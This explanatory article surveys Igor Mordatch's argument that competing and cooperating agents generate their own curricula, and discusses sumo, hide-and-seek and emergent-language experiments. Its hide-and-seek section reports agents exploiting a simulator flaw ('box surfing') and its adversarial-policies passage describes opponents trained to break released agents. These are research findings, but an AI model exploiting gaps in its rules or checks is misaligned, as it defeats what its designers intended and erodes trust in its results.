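# Igor Mordatch's view of multi-agent interaction as a driver of emergent intelligence

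## What is the argument, and how does it relate to the autocurricula manifesto?

Igor Mordatch is a researcher in machine learning and robotics. Between 2017 and 2019, he and several co-authors argued that artificial agents can drive one another's learning. When agents compete, cooperate or communicate, each one's progress changes the problem the others face, so agents in a simple setting can learn abilities that no designer built in. Most of this work came out of OpenAI, where Mordatch then worked. In March 2019, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a broader version of the idea as a manifesto. They called the process an "autocurriculum", a term that is still used.

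Mordatch came to the subject from animation and robot control. A biography from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where he gave a seminar in March 2016, lists a doctorate from the University of Washington, visits to Stanford and Pixar's research group, and a postdoctoral position at Berkeley with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. The seminar already included the later theme that complex movement should arise from a few core principles, without demonstrations to copy or extensive manual engineering. After OpenAI he moved to Google Brain. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper he co-wrote, lists him at Google DeepMind.

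### The basic terms

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes an environment and acts in it. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, such as a point for every game it wins. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule (here a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

An agent rarely learns a hard skill from a hard task alone, because if it never succeeds, it never gets any reward to learn from. Designers therefore often use a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that usually go from easier to harder. In self-play, the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so designers don't have to build opponents for it. Behaviour is emergent when training produces it without any reward term or instruction that specifies it directly. For example, if a simulated wrestler is rewarded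 only for winning and learns to duck, the ducking is emergent.

One term comes from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

### The argument, step by step

Nearly all the texts have several authors, so it is risky to credit any one phrase to Mordatch. The exception is a talk. Mordatch (2019), in *Multi-Agent Interaction and Online Optimization in AI*, spoke for himself alone on 13 December 2019, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The abstract, which NeurIPS lists as *Multi-Agent Interaction and Online Optimization in RL*, is short but covers both ends of the argument. Two texts from 2017 supply the middle. None of the three lays the argument out as a list of premises, but put together they come to this:

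1. A specified task bounds what an agent can learn from it. In the NeurIPS abstract Mordatch writes that the need to specify tasks limits the complexity that training can ultimately reach. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, with Mordatch as last author, present it more as a problem of labour: a highly complex task normally requires a highly complex environment, and those are difficult to create.

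2. Other learners make a simple environment harder as they improve. Bansal and colleagues give the game of Go as their example. Its rules are very simple and the strategies needed to win are extremely complex, because the complexity comes from the players.

3. An opponent of equal skill sets the right difficulty. Mordatch and five co-authors describe this as a natural curriculum in OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), a blog post of 8 June. The skill of the competitors determines how hard the environment is, and for an agent that competes against clones of itself the match is exact.

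4. The pressure to improve therefore need not end. This is the second property that the same OpenAI post attributes to multi-agent environments: they have "no stable equilibrium", so that however smart an agent is, it always has a reason to get smarter.

Mordatch concludes that agents that train with one another can become more capable than any task written by a designer would make them. In 2019 he described this as "open-ended growth of complexity". An open-ended process keeps producing new and more complex behaviour without a fixed end point.

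The designer still has to write the rules of the game, build the arena and decide who gets the reward, but no longer has to specify what it takes to win, which becomes more demanding as the opponents improve. The bound in step 1 therefore remains, but it now depends on the richness of the game instead of the difficulty of a task. That is a gain if rich games are easier to write than hard tasks, and Go suggests that they sometimes are.

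Competition is one of several ways around handwritten tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues, including Mordatch, address the same problem in robotics, where they call manual reward design untenable as the range of tasks grows. Their method uses no opponents. A model learns to predict how many time steps remain before the robot reaches its goal, and the reward for each action is the amount by which that prediction falls. As far as the published record shows, Mordatch has not withdrawn the multi-agent argument, but he has since worked on other ways around the same problem.

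In practice, step 3 needed help. Bansal and colleagues first trained each agent against the most recent version of its opponent, but one agent became more skilled early on and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better. The problem is easiest to see in asymmetric games such as a penalty shootout. The kicker and the goalkeeper have separate policies, so neither can play against a copy of itself, and the training procedure has to keep them equally skilled. The paper's introduction calls the result a "perfect curriculum", which is generous.

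The argument is attractive because agents that keep learning keep changing the environment for one another, but ordinary reinforcement learning also copes badly with that change. The June 2017 post mainly announced MADDPG, an algorithm for this problem. During training, MADDPG gives each agent a "critic", a second network that estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all the agents. OpenAI said this information makes an unpredictable environment predictable. The agents act without the critic after training.

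### From confidence to promise

The claims became more cautious over two and a half years. The June 2017 claim was that the pressure to get smarter is always there in competitive environments, and that these environments are "stepping stones on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That October, in *Competitive Self Play*, the blog post accompanying the competition paper, OpenAI promised an environment that is always the right difficulty and expressed "increasing confidence" that self-play would be a core part of powerful AI systems. In September 2019, announcing a hide-and-seek experiment, OpenAI wrote that agents adapting to one another "may one day" produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. Three months later, Mordatch said in a talk that multi-agent interaction "holds promise".

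Some of the softening may come from differences in genre and authorship, since company blogs and workshop abstracts follow different conventions. It is also selective. The NeurIPS abstract states the first premise without qualification (the need to specify tasks *bounds* complexity) and hedges only the open-ended conclusion. The abstract also treats interaction as one of two ingredients. The other is online optimization, by which Mordatch meant that a system keeps optimizing after its training ends, whereas most systems stop improving at deployment. He gave the second half of the talk to online optimization, which suggests that he did not think interaction alone was enough.

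The abstract adds one claim that the 2017 texts lack. Mordatch writes that multi-agent interaction leads to skills more relevant to humans than those that come from intrinsic motivation, which means rewarding an agent for novelty, such as reaching rarely visited states, instead of for a task. This claim is about the kind of skill rather than the amount, and the hide-and-seek experiments have to support it. The kind of skill matters because one that wins one game may be useless elsewhere. None of the four steps mentions transfer, which is when what an agent learned in one setting helps it do better in another.

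### Older roots

Bansal, Mordatch and their colleagues trace self-play to TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, which learned by playing against itself and was the first to compete with human experts. They also relate their work to that of Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures, including their bodies, in a simulated physical world. A biological idea underlies both. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote about arms races between and within species, in which better hunters select for better escapers and vice versa. The DeepMind manifesto also starts from biology.

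### The manifesto of March 2019

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitary player at a Go board. The player places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Bansal and colleagues also use Go as an example, but this version starts without the opponent, which illustrates steps 1 and 2 of the argument more vividly than the 2017 texts do.

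Leibo and colleagues argue that AI research had been training agents alone. Laboratories built ever richer three-dimensional worlds, but the agents became only as clever as those worlds required. Further progress meant building more worlds, which they compare to designing video games. They call the engineering problem of generating many interesting environments the "problem problem." They propose that life on Earth solved its own version because each species is part of the environment of the others. For example, early photosynthesizers filled the air with oxygen, and every organism that depends on oxygen evolved in the conditions those photosynthesizers created.

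An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another, without a designer choosing it. In the manifesto, a player has to make a strategic choice, such as whether to attack or defend, and learn how to carry it out through a long series of elementary movements. Suppose one player switches from strategy A to strategy B. The second player's reply may not have mattered against A, but some replies do well against B and others do badly, so the second player now has something to learn. Once it has learned a good reply, the first player may have reason to switch again.

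This leads to an unusual view of exploration, which Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation". An agent always does whatever currently works best, and it still ends up in new situations because what works best keeps changing. In the standard account, by contrast, an agent must sometimes give up the best action it knows to try others that might be better. Complex behaviour almost never appears by chance, especially when two or more agents have to find it jointly. But a rival's change of strategy can push an agent out of a mediocre habit that random trial would never have broken.

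Such challenges can come from outside or from inside. External challenges come from competition between units of the same kind, such as two players, two species or two firms. Arms races and self-play are both examples. Most of what Mordatch and his co-authors wrote about curricula concerns external challenges.

A challenge from inside threatens the unity of a group whose members have their own interests. The manifesto's standard case is a shared pasture. Each herder gains by grazing one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders ruin the pasture, and no single herder can prevent it by holding back. This is a social dilemma, in which what is rational for each member is bad for the group. Escaping it requires many members to change at once, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that institutions, by which they mean systems of rules, norms or beliefs, can bring this about.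 A rule that the group punishes overgrazing, for example, changes each herder's incentives. They saw hints of this in a 2018 simulation experiment by Edward Hughes and others, in which some agents learned to punish those who over-exploited a common resource.

But punishing takes effort, and each member would rather leave it to somebody else. The institution that solved the first dilemma has therefore created another, about who maintains it. A further institution can solve that one, but it creates a further dilemma. Leibo and colleagues argue that this regress generates challenges of growing scope, and so a curriculum that comes from cooperation. This argument is the most original part of the manifesto and also the least secure. Other theorists have built models in which the regress stops. Leibo and colleagues reply that those models rest on unrealistic assumptions, for example that watching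 for offenders takes little effort. The manifesto lists as an open question whether anyone can formally state the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas.

### How the two positions differ

The influence ran in both directions. In the manifesto, Leibo and colleagues cite the simulated sumo wrestlers of the 2017 competition paper as a recent example of self-play. Six months later, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hide-and-seek paper that Mordatch co-wrote, used the manifesto's word in its title and credited the manifesto for it. OpenAI had therefore published the substance of the competitive argument before the manifesto appeared, but the vocabulary and the wider theory came from DeepMind. The two groups later worked together. dblp's *Igor Mordatch* lists him as a co-author with Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, two of the manifesto's four authors, on the 2021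 paper that introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests for multi-agent learning, and with Leibo again in 2022 and 2023.

Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a second source of pressure on agents, alongside competition. Mordatch and his colleagues studied cooperation too. In March 2017, OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) hypothesized that true language understanding will come from agents that learn words together with the words' effects on the world. But the June post stated its two general properties for environments where agents compete for resources, and it treated cooperation as something agents might learn under that competitive pressure.

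The 2017 papers and the manifesto also differ, at least in emphasis, on whether intelligence belongs to individuals or communities. The papers are about what a single trained agent can do, while the manifesto attributes moon landings and symphonies to communities and treats the community as the truly intelligent unit.

The largest difference is over whether the process leads to lasting progress. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." An autocurriculum may learn and unlearn the same things forever, and every animal species has rivals, but only humans have built an internet. They explain this by memory. Humans pass on what they have learned with unusual fidelity, so innovations outlast the circumstances that produced them and later ones can build on them. A larger population also forgets less, because a skill is less likely to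 be lost when one expert dies. More people means more competition and more invention, and invention in turn supports more people. This account of human history is a hypothesis, and the manifesto reports no new experiment to test it. But its warning about step 4 is correct, since learning can go in circles even in a simple children's game.

### Does the pressure ever end?

If a learner in rock-paper-scissors trains only against its latest opponent, and that opponent plays rock, the learner's best response is paper. The opponent then switches to scissors, the learner to rock, and the opponent to paper, and soon both have played all three moves. Each new move beats the other player's current move, so during training this looks like steady progress, but neither player is any better after three thousand changes than after three. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly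 chases its own tail".

The game also has an equilibrium. Let an opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The average payoffs of the three possible replies are:

- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, playing paper earns 1/2 − 1/4, or a quarter of a point per round on average. The average payoffs for playing rock, paper and scissors always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can be exploited. They are all zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are each one third. When both players use that mixture, neither gains by changing, and the pressure to get smarter is gone.

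Taken literally, then, the claim that multi-agent environments have no equilibrium is false. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if mixtures count as strategies. A defender of the June 2017 post could point to the word "stable". Learners in rock-paper-scissors may well circle the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time, without settling on it, and biologists have described populations whose numbers oscillate in the same way. But this defense doesn't support the post's claim about agents getting smarter, because these learners keep changing their strategies without getting smarter.

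Training against earlier opponents stops the circling. If the learner has to do well against a pool of all of them, and the pool holds rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, no single move beats it. This is one reason practitioners keep old policies. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play algorithms generally train against as large and diverse a set of past policies as possible, because an old policy can return if a newer generation has forgotten how to beat it. Bansal and colleagues' use of random older opponents has the same effect, although their immediate reason for it was that one agent kept getting far ahead of the other in skill.

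In a game this small, however, a learner with memory reaches the equilibrium and then has nothing more to learn. The argument also needs a large strategy space. Go is finite and has an equilibrium too, but it has so many possible strategies that the equilibrium doesn't limit training in practice. The manifesto cites DeepMind's own Go and chess programs as examples. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences of human experts, and later dropped some of them for new variations. AlphaZero's favourite chess openings came and went during training. Dropping an old opening can look like more cycling through the same strategies, and Leibo and colleagues only presume that the programs had found the discarded lines to be inferior. Given the strength of the finished programs, that is the natural interpretation.

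Size alone does not guarantee continued improvement. In a game with a million strategies arranged in a ring, each beating the one before it, a learner without memory would return to its starting point after a million steps. In Go, unlike in the ring, beating a stronger player takes more skill than beating a weaker one. Step 4 therefore holds under conditions that the 2017 texts leave unstated: the game is too large to exhaust, better strategies require more ability, and training keeps enough of the past that old weaknesses do not return. Even then, the pressure to improve lasts only while there is more to learn from the game.

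## What did the experiments with competing agents show?

Mordatch and his co-authors tested the part of the argument about competition in two studies. In October 2017, Bansal and colleagues matched simulated bodies against each other in four short games. The hide-and-seek study of September 2019 added teams, movable objects and far more training. Both studies used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update, so neither result depended on a new learning algorithm.

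### Four games, two bodies

The agents in the 2017 experiments had one of two bodies: an "ant" with four legs and eight motorised joints, or a humanoid with 17 motorised joints. They competed in four games. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to reach the far side first. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out of the ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. An agent gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. In Sumo, both agents lost 1,000 points for a draw, which discouraged stalling.

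A humanoid that cannot stand up almost never wins by random flailing, so Bansal and colleagues added a helper reward at every step for basics such as staying upright and moving towards the goal, and then faded it out. At time step *t* the agent received

*r*ₜ = *α* *s*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *R*ₜ

where *s*ₜ is the helper reward and *R*ₜ is the win-or-lose reward, which is zero until the last step. The weight *α* fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training, and after that only the result of the match counted.

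The agents learned behaviors that were not specified in any reward term. Blockers learned to raise an arm, and runners learned to duck under it. Humanoid wrestlers took up a stable stance and head-butted each other. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers darted left and right in front of the ball to fool the goalkeeper.

To test whether the helper reward had taught the agents their moves, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept it throughout, alongside the reward for winning. These agents lost clearly to the ones whose helper reward had faded. The wrestlers among them only stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting, which a properly trained goalkeeper easily stopped. The elaborate moves therefore came from competition, but the helper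 reward was also essential, because without it the agents could not find the reward for winning at all. The goalkeeper also kept two bonuses throughout training, 500 points for touching the ball in a successful defence and 500 for still standing afterwards. Bansal and colleagues added them because they made the defending look more realistic, so that part of the behaviour was not emergent.

The designers had to write a second curriculum too, so two handmade curricula ran alongside the "natural" one of improving opponents. When the ball and players always started in the same places, the kicker learned a shot that worked only from there. When the starting positions varied widely from the beginning, it never learned to kick. The designers therefore started with little variation and increased it gradually.

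### Which opponent to train against

To measure how much the choice of opponent mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained four Sumo agents for each body. One always met the latest version of its opponent, and the others met versions drawn at random from a longer or shorter stretch of the past. The four then played one another at equal amounts of training. Their average win rates were:

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
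|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Most recent fifth of history | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Most recent half of history | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Whole history | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Many matches ended in draws, so the rates in a column do not average one half. Training against the latest opponent, which should be the closest match in skill, produced the weakest agent for both bodies. The humanoid did best with opponents from the more recent half of the history, and the ant did best with opponents from all of it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a fair opponent in a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. If so, the right difficulty depends on the body and the game, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

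During long training, agents also became good at beating their particular opponent but did poorly against others, such as those from a separate training run. An agent's win rate rose and fell as it and its opponent adapted to each other. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies together in a pool, where each played against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid wrestler from the pool clearly beat the best of three trained by ordinary self-play. Pool training made little difference for the ant, perhaps because separate ant runs all produced similar policies.

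In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how serious such weaknesses could be. They froze the agents that OpenAI had released, which had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, and trained new opponents for 20 million steps solely to beat them. In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker won 86% of games, against 47% for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner, which only had to get past it, lost control of its own body.

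Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so an unusual opponent was not enough to make the runner collapse. The runner lost because of the posture it saw the adversarial blocker take. When Gleave and colleagues hid that blocker's position from the runner, it won 99% of games, although hiding a normal blocker's position made it do worse. In humanoid Sumo, where an agent that falls loses at once, the attack was less reliable. A wrestler that knelt in the centre of the ring beat one of the three released agents 88% of the time but did worse than the normal opponents against the other two.

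This matters for the condition that better strategies must require more ability. A policy that could not stand beat one that could run, even though sumo and football look like games in which more skilled players beat less skilled ones. Gleave and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious with self-play, which assumes that skill works this way. Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker fixed that weakness, but repeating the attack exposed another. The released agents had trained in pairs, though, and might have been less vulnerable if they had trained against a mixed pool of opponents.

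### The wind test

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether skills learned in wrestling transferred to another task. They put a humanoid trained in Sumo into the arena alone and hit it with a gust of simulated wind every 50 steps. At the weakest force, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average before it fell or left the arena, while a humanoid trained alone to walk lasted 179. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95 steps.

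This is real transfer, since the wrestler had never encountered wind. On average, the walker stayed up for about 129 steps after the weakest wind began and about 45 after the strongest, so the result is less dramatic than OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that agents trained to walk would "fall over immediately". The wrestler's advantage shrank as the wind got stronger.

The result is also hard to interpret because it compares the wrestler with a walker, which earns its reward by moving forward. The wrestler trains to stay upright while being shoved, and its helper reward left out the usual term for speed. A humanoid trained alone to stand under random pushes would have been a better comparison, because it would show whether the opponent mattered or only the shoving.

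### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Bowen Baker, Mordatch and five colleagues studied tool use instead of body control. Their agents are simple shapes that can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The arena contains walls, boxes and ramps, arranged differently in each game. An agent sees only what is in front of it and in its line of sight.

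At each step the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Because the team shares the reward, a hider gains nothing by hiding while a teammate is visible. Each game starts with a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents receive nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

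Six stages followed:

1. **Running and chasing.** Seekers learned to pursue hiders, and hiders learned to run away.
2. **Forts.** After about 25 million games, hiders used the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and sit inside.
3. **Ramps.** After 75 million more, seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort and climb over.
4. **Ramp defence.** Only 10 million games later, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built.
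5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it to the fort.
6. **Surf defence.** Hiders locked every spare box before building.

Each new strategy changed which behaviours were worth learning next. A ramp has no value to a seeker that can catch hiders by running. Once the hiders are behind walls, running no longer works, and a seeker that happens to use a ramp to get over a wall gets a reward that no other behaviour brings. Only then does the position of the ramps matter to the hiders. They learned to counter the ramps quickly, probably because they could already drag and lock objects and only had to do the same with ramps. Surfing took another 270 million games, and it requires several steps in the right order, most of which bring no reward on their own.

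Unlike players in rock-paper-scissors, the hiders did not return to an earlier strategy but kept building forts and added precautions. The manifesto warns that cycling and forgetting may keep agents from building on earlier strategies in this way. Hide-and-seek is a good example of agents doing so, although the sequence of strategies is short.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since the hiders seemed to have removed the only way in. Surfing was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it could move the box too. Nobody had planned surfing, so it supports the claim that competing agents find strategies their designers did not specify. It is also an example of learners exploiting a gap in the rules, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) documents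 across machine learning.

### How much came from the designers, and how much from scale?

Hide-and-seek has a simpler reward than the 2017 games, with no helper reward to phase out. More of its design is in the arena, where the researchers had to provide ramps of the right height for climbing the boxes and give agents the ability to lock objects. The agents learned to use these objects through competition, but the choice of objects limited which uses were possible. The agents also got through fewer of the stages in tests where the arenas varied less from game to game.

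The sequence also needed a lot of computing. With the standard settings, agents took 31.7 billion frames, each a single time step of the game, to learn ramp defence. The batch size, or the amount of experience used in each update of the policy, was critical. OpenAI reported that runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed. They might have reached it with more games. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches saved a good deal of time but did not greatly reduce the number of games required. Since reducing only the batch size produced a shorter sequence, the pressure to improve was not enough by itself.

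Baker and colleagues described the game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and presented the work as a proof of concept. The six stages therefore show that an autocurriculum can go further than its designers expected, which is a much weaker finding than open-ended growth.

### Competition against curiosity

In December 2019, Mordatch claimed that interaction leads to more human-relevant skills than intrinsic motivation does. The claim rests on a comparison in the same arena. Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for novelty, measured by a running count of the situations the agents visited. The designer has to decide what counts as a situation. In one version it was only the positions of the boxes, which gave the agents a direct incentive to move them. In another it was everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

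In both versions, the agents moved objects about without apparent direction and built nothing like a fort. They did less with the objects as the description of a situation became more detailed. One would expect this from counting, because when many details can vary, almost any small movement produces a new situation. OpenAI inferred that competition would be a more scalable way to produce human-relevant skills as environments grow.

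The contrast in the recorded behaviour is clear, but it does not show that competition in general leads to skills that people would value. Hiding behind walls is a human-relevant skill partly because people chose a human game, and a different contest might reward something useless. Rewarding an agent for novelty does not favour a closed ring of boxes over any other arrangement. The experiment shows that this kind of curiosity is a poor way to get shelters, and gives some reason to doubt that it works in complicated worlds.

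### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues proposed a separate set of tests for whether agents had learned anything in hide-and-seek that they could use elsewhere. The number of stages doesn't measure this, and neither does an agent's win rate, because its opponents improve at the same time. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had first been trained to seek novelty and agents that started from nothing.

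Two of the tasks mainly tested memory. In one, the agent was fixed in place, watched objects disappear to the left or right, and had to say how many went each way. In the other, it had to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. A third task required it to lock several boxes in an order it had to discover. The last two were construction tasks, one to move boxes to marked spots and the other to build a shelter around a cylinder.

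On three tasks (lock and return, locking in order, and building on marked spots), the hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better than both baselines, which were agents trained on novelty and agents that started from nothing. The agents trained on novelty did slightly better on counting. On shelter construction, the hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as the agents that started from nothing, but took a little longer. OpenAI acknowledged that the earlier training did not drastically improve performance or learning speed.

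The shelter result is the most awkward for the argument. These agents had built shelters in millions of games, but that experience did not help them build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues think the skills were tied to the situation in which the agents had learned them. If so, the agents carried over a better way of representing objects and positions to the three successful tasks, but not their skill at building. Baker and colleagues expected more varied environments to help, which is plausible but leaves more of the work to the designer.

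### Replications and later experiments

Other groups have reproduced the stages. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a new training system that reached the same hide-and-seek solution as OpenAI up to five times faster, and solved a harder variant with more than 15,000 processor cores. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, and all four stages up to ramp defence appeared. Both papers show that the result does not depend on OpenAI's software, but they are not fully independent checks because Yi Wu, a co-author of the original study, also worked on both.

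Chen and colleagues show that a good curriculum depends on where matches start as well as on the strength of the opponent. Self-play supplies better opponents but usually starts every match from the same kind of position, which can be wasteful. Suppose a player must win *n* rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row to get any reward, and the match ends at the first failure. With random play the chance of success is 1/3ⁿ, so for ten rounds the player gets a reward about once in 59,000 matches. If training starts from the last round and works backwards, the experience required grows in proportion to *n* instead of exponentially. This small game has a known equilibrium, where the pressure to improve ends, and Chen and colleagues measure how soon training reaches it. In hide-and-seek, their method restarts matches from positions where the agents' estimates of their prospects are changing quickly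 or disagree, and it needed half as many samples as plain self-play.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the developer MirroS, returns to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained AI model. One hider and one seeker see the arena through generated images, act by writing short programs, and keep notes on what worked, which they review and add to after each round of five games. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth (at most 50). In 2019, these behaviors took 25 million and 100 million games. The report warns against treating the difference as a measure of efficiency, because the new agents already knew about ramps and walls from their earlier training and only had to learn to handle them. The result is also weak evidence about emergence, since competition may have prompted the agents to use a ramp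 but they did not have to discover what a ramp is for.

The best test of competition itself comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones against each other, rewarding them mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of the opponent. They also trained a drone alone with the same rewards, so the two methods differed only in whether there was a rival. On the harder of two tracks, with obstacles, the drone trained alone completed no three-lap runs in 50 attempts, while the drone trained against a rival could race there. The usual method, which rewards a drone at every moment for getting closer to the next gate, failed on both tracks when they had obstacles, because going around an obstacle means first moving away from the gate. Across all the simulated races, the drone trained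 against a rival won 91% on average.

The competitive drone learned to block, and it flew more cautiously once its opponent had crashed. Its skill also carried over from simulation to real drones better than with the usual method. Average speed differed from the simulation by 0.43 metres per second instead of 0.76, and there were fewer crashes. But the weakness that Bansal and colleagues saw in 2017 came back. In three real races against an unfamiliar opponent that lost to every other drone, the competitive drone crashed all three times, twice while it was clearly ahead.

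## What did the experiments with cooperation and communication show?

Competition keeps agents learning because an opponent exploits any weakness. Agents that share a reward have no opponent, so the pressure to learn has to come from the task. In Mordatch's work on communication, it came from giving one agent information that another needed.

### Inventing a language

OpenAI announced the first results in March 2017. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, describe a flat simulated world with a few coloured agents and landmarks. At every time step, an agent can move, turn its gaze, and either send one of up to 20 symbols to all the others or stay silent. Each agent has a private goal made up of an action (go to, look at, or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should do it. For example, the red agent's goal may be for the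 blue agent to go to the red landmark, but the blue agent cannot see that goal. All agents receive the same total reward, so the blue agent gains by helping once it knows what to do.

The symbols have no meaning at the start and acquire it through training. Mordatch and Abbeel took the unusual step of making the whole simulation differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a slight change in any of the policy's parameters would change the reward. Training uses these calculated rates of change, called the gradient, to adjust the parameters toward higher reward over batches of 1,024 random worlds.

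This calculation fails when the network has to choose a single symbol. If symbol 7 scores higher than symbol 12, a slight change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same, so there is no slope to follow. During training, the Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the choice with a blend of symbols. It adds random noise to the network's score for each symbol and turns the results into weights that add up to one, for example 90% of symbol 7 and 10% of symbol 12. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass from the listener's behaviour back to the speaker's network. After training, the agents send single symbols.

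In tests, agents with symbols scored −0.392 and agents without them scored −0.920, where closer to zero is better. Without symbols, agents could only head for the middle of the landmarks. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that such a gap can mislead, because a communication channel adds capacity to the network, which may help learning even if no information passes between the agents. That explanation is unlikely here, because the agents in this comparison could not see one another and had no way except symbols to find out about a goal that concerned them.

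In one exchange among three agents, the red agent sends GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT, which asks the blue agent to go to the red landmark. The researchers supplied the English labels. The blue agent sends RED-AGENT, GREEN, LOOKAT, and the green agent stays silent, presumably because its goal concerns only itself. The agents have separate symbols for a red landmark and a red agent, and the order of the symbols does not matter. In worlds with two agents, however, GOTO usually came first, which let the listener set off towards the middle of the landmarks before it learned which one to visit. In worlds with only one kind of action, the agents formed no symbol for it.

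The language is compositional, since agents combine symbols instead of using a separate symbol for every message. It also worked in some situations that training had not included. But when two agents sent the same listener to different landmarks, the listener went to a point between the landmarks. A person would pick one or ask, so the symbols seem to work partly as steering signals.

Mordatch and Abbeel also switched the symbols off and let agents see each other. Agents then pointed by looking at the target. When the researchers hid gaze too, the agent with the goal walked to the target to guide the other agent there, although it received no reward for going. If the other agent could neither see nor hear, the agent with the goal pushed it.

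### What the designers added

OpenAI openly reported that the agents' first languages were not what the researchers wanted and had to be fixed. Some agents used a single symbol with pauses in between, like Morse code, so the researchers added a small penalty for every utterance and favoured finishing quickly.

Other agents used one symbol for a whole sentence. That is a reasonable solution in a small world. With three agents, two actions and three landmarks there are 18 possible requests, and 20 symbols can cover them one by one. A compositional language needs only eight words, but nothing in the task requires one. Mordatch and Abbeel tried a smaller limit on the vocabulary, and training got stuck with different concepts sharing a symbol. They kept the limit at 20 and rewarded agents for reusing common symbols. The reward for sending symbol *c*ₖ is the logarithm of

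*p*(*c*ₖ) = *n*ₖ / (*α* + *n* − 1)

where *n*ₖ is how often agents have sent that symbol, *n* is the number of symbols they have sent in total, and *α* is a constant that allows for new symbols. If *α* is negligible, a symbol that makes up half of all utterances costs about 0.7 and one that makes up a hundredth costs about 4.6. Agents therefore do better with a few words that they use often.

Agents also invented words such as "top-most" and "left-most", which depended on a shared map. The designers gave each agent its own randomly rotated coordinate frame, and the agents switched to colours. Finally, each agent had to predict the others' goals from their messages, and all of them earned more when the predictions were accurate:

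*r* = −Σ ‖predicted goal − actual goal‖²

The agents did not use these predictions to choose their actions. The term was meant to help training escape poor solutions, and it directly favours messages that reveal the sender's goal.

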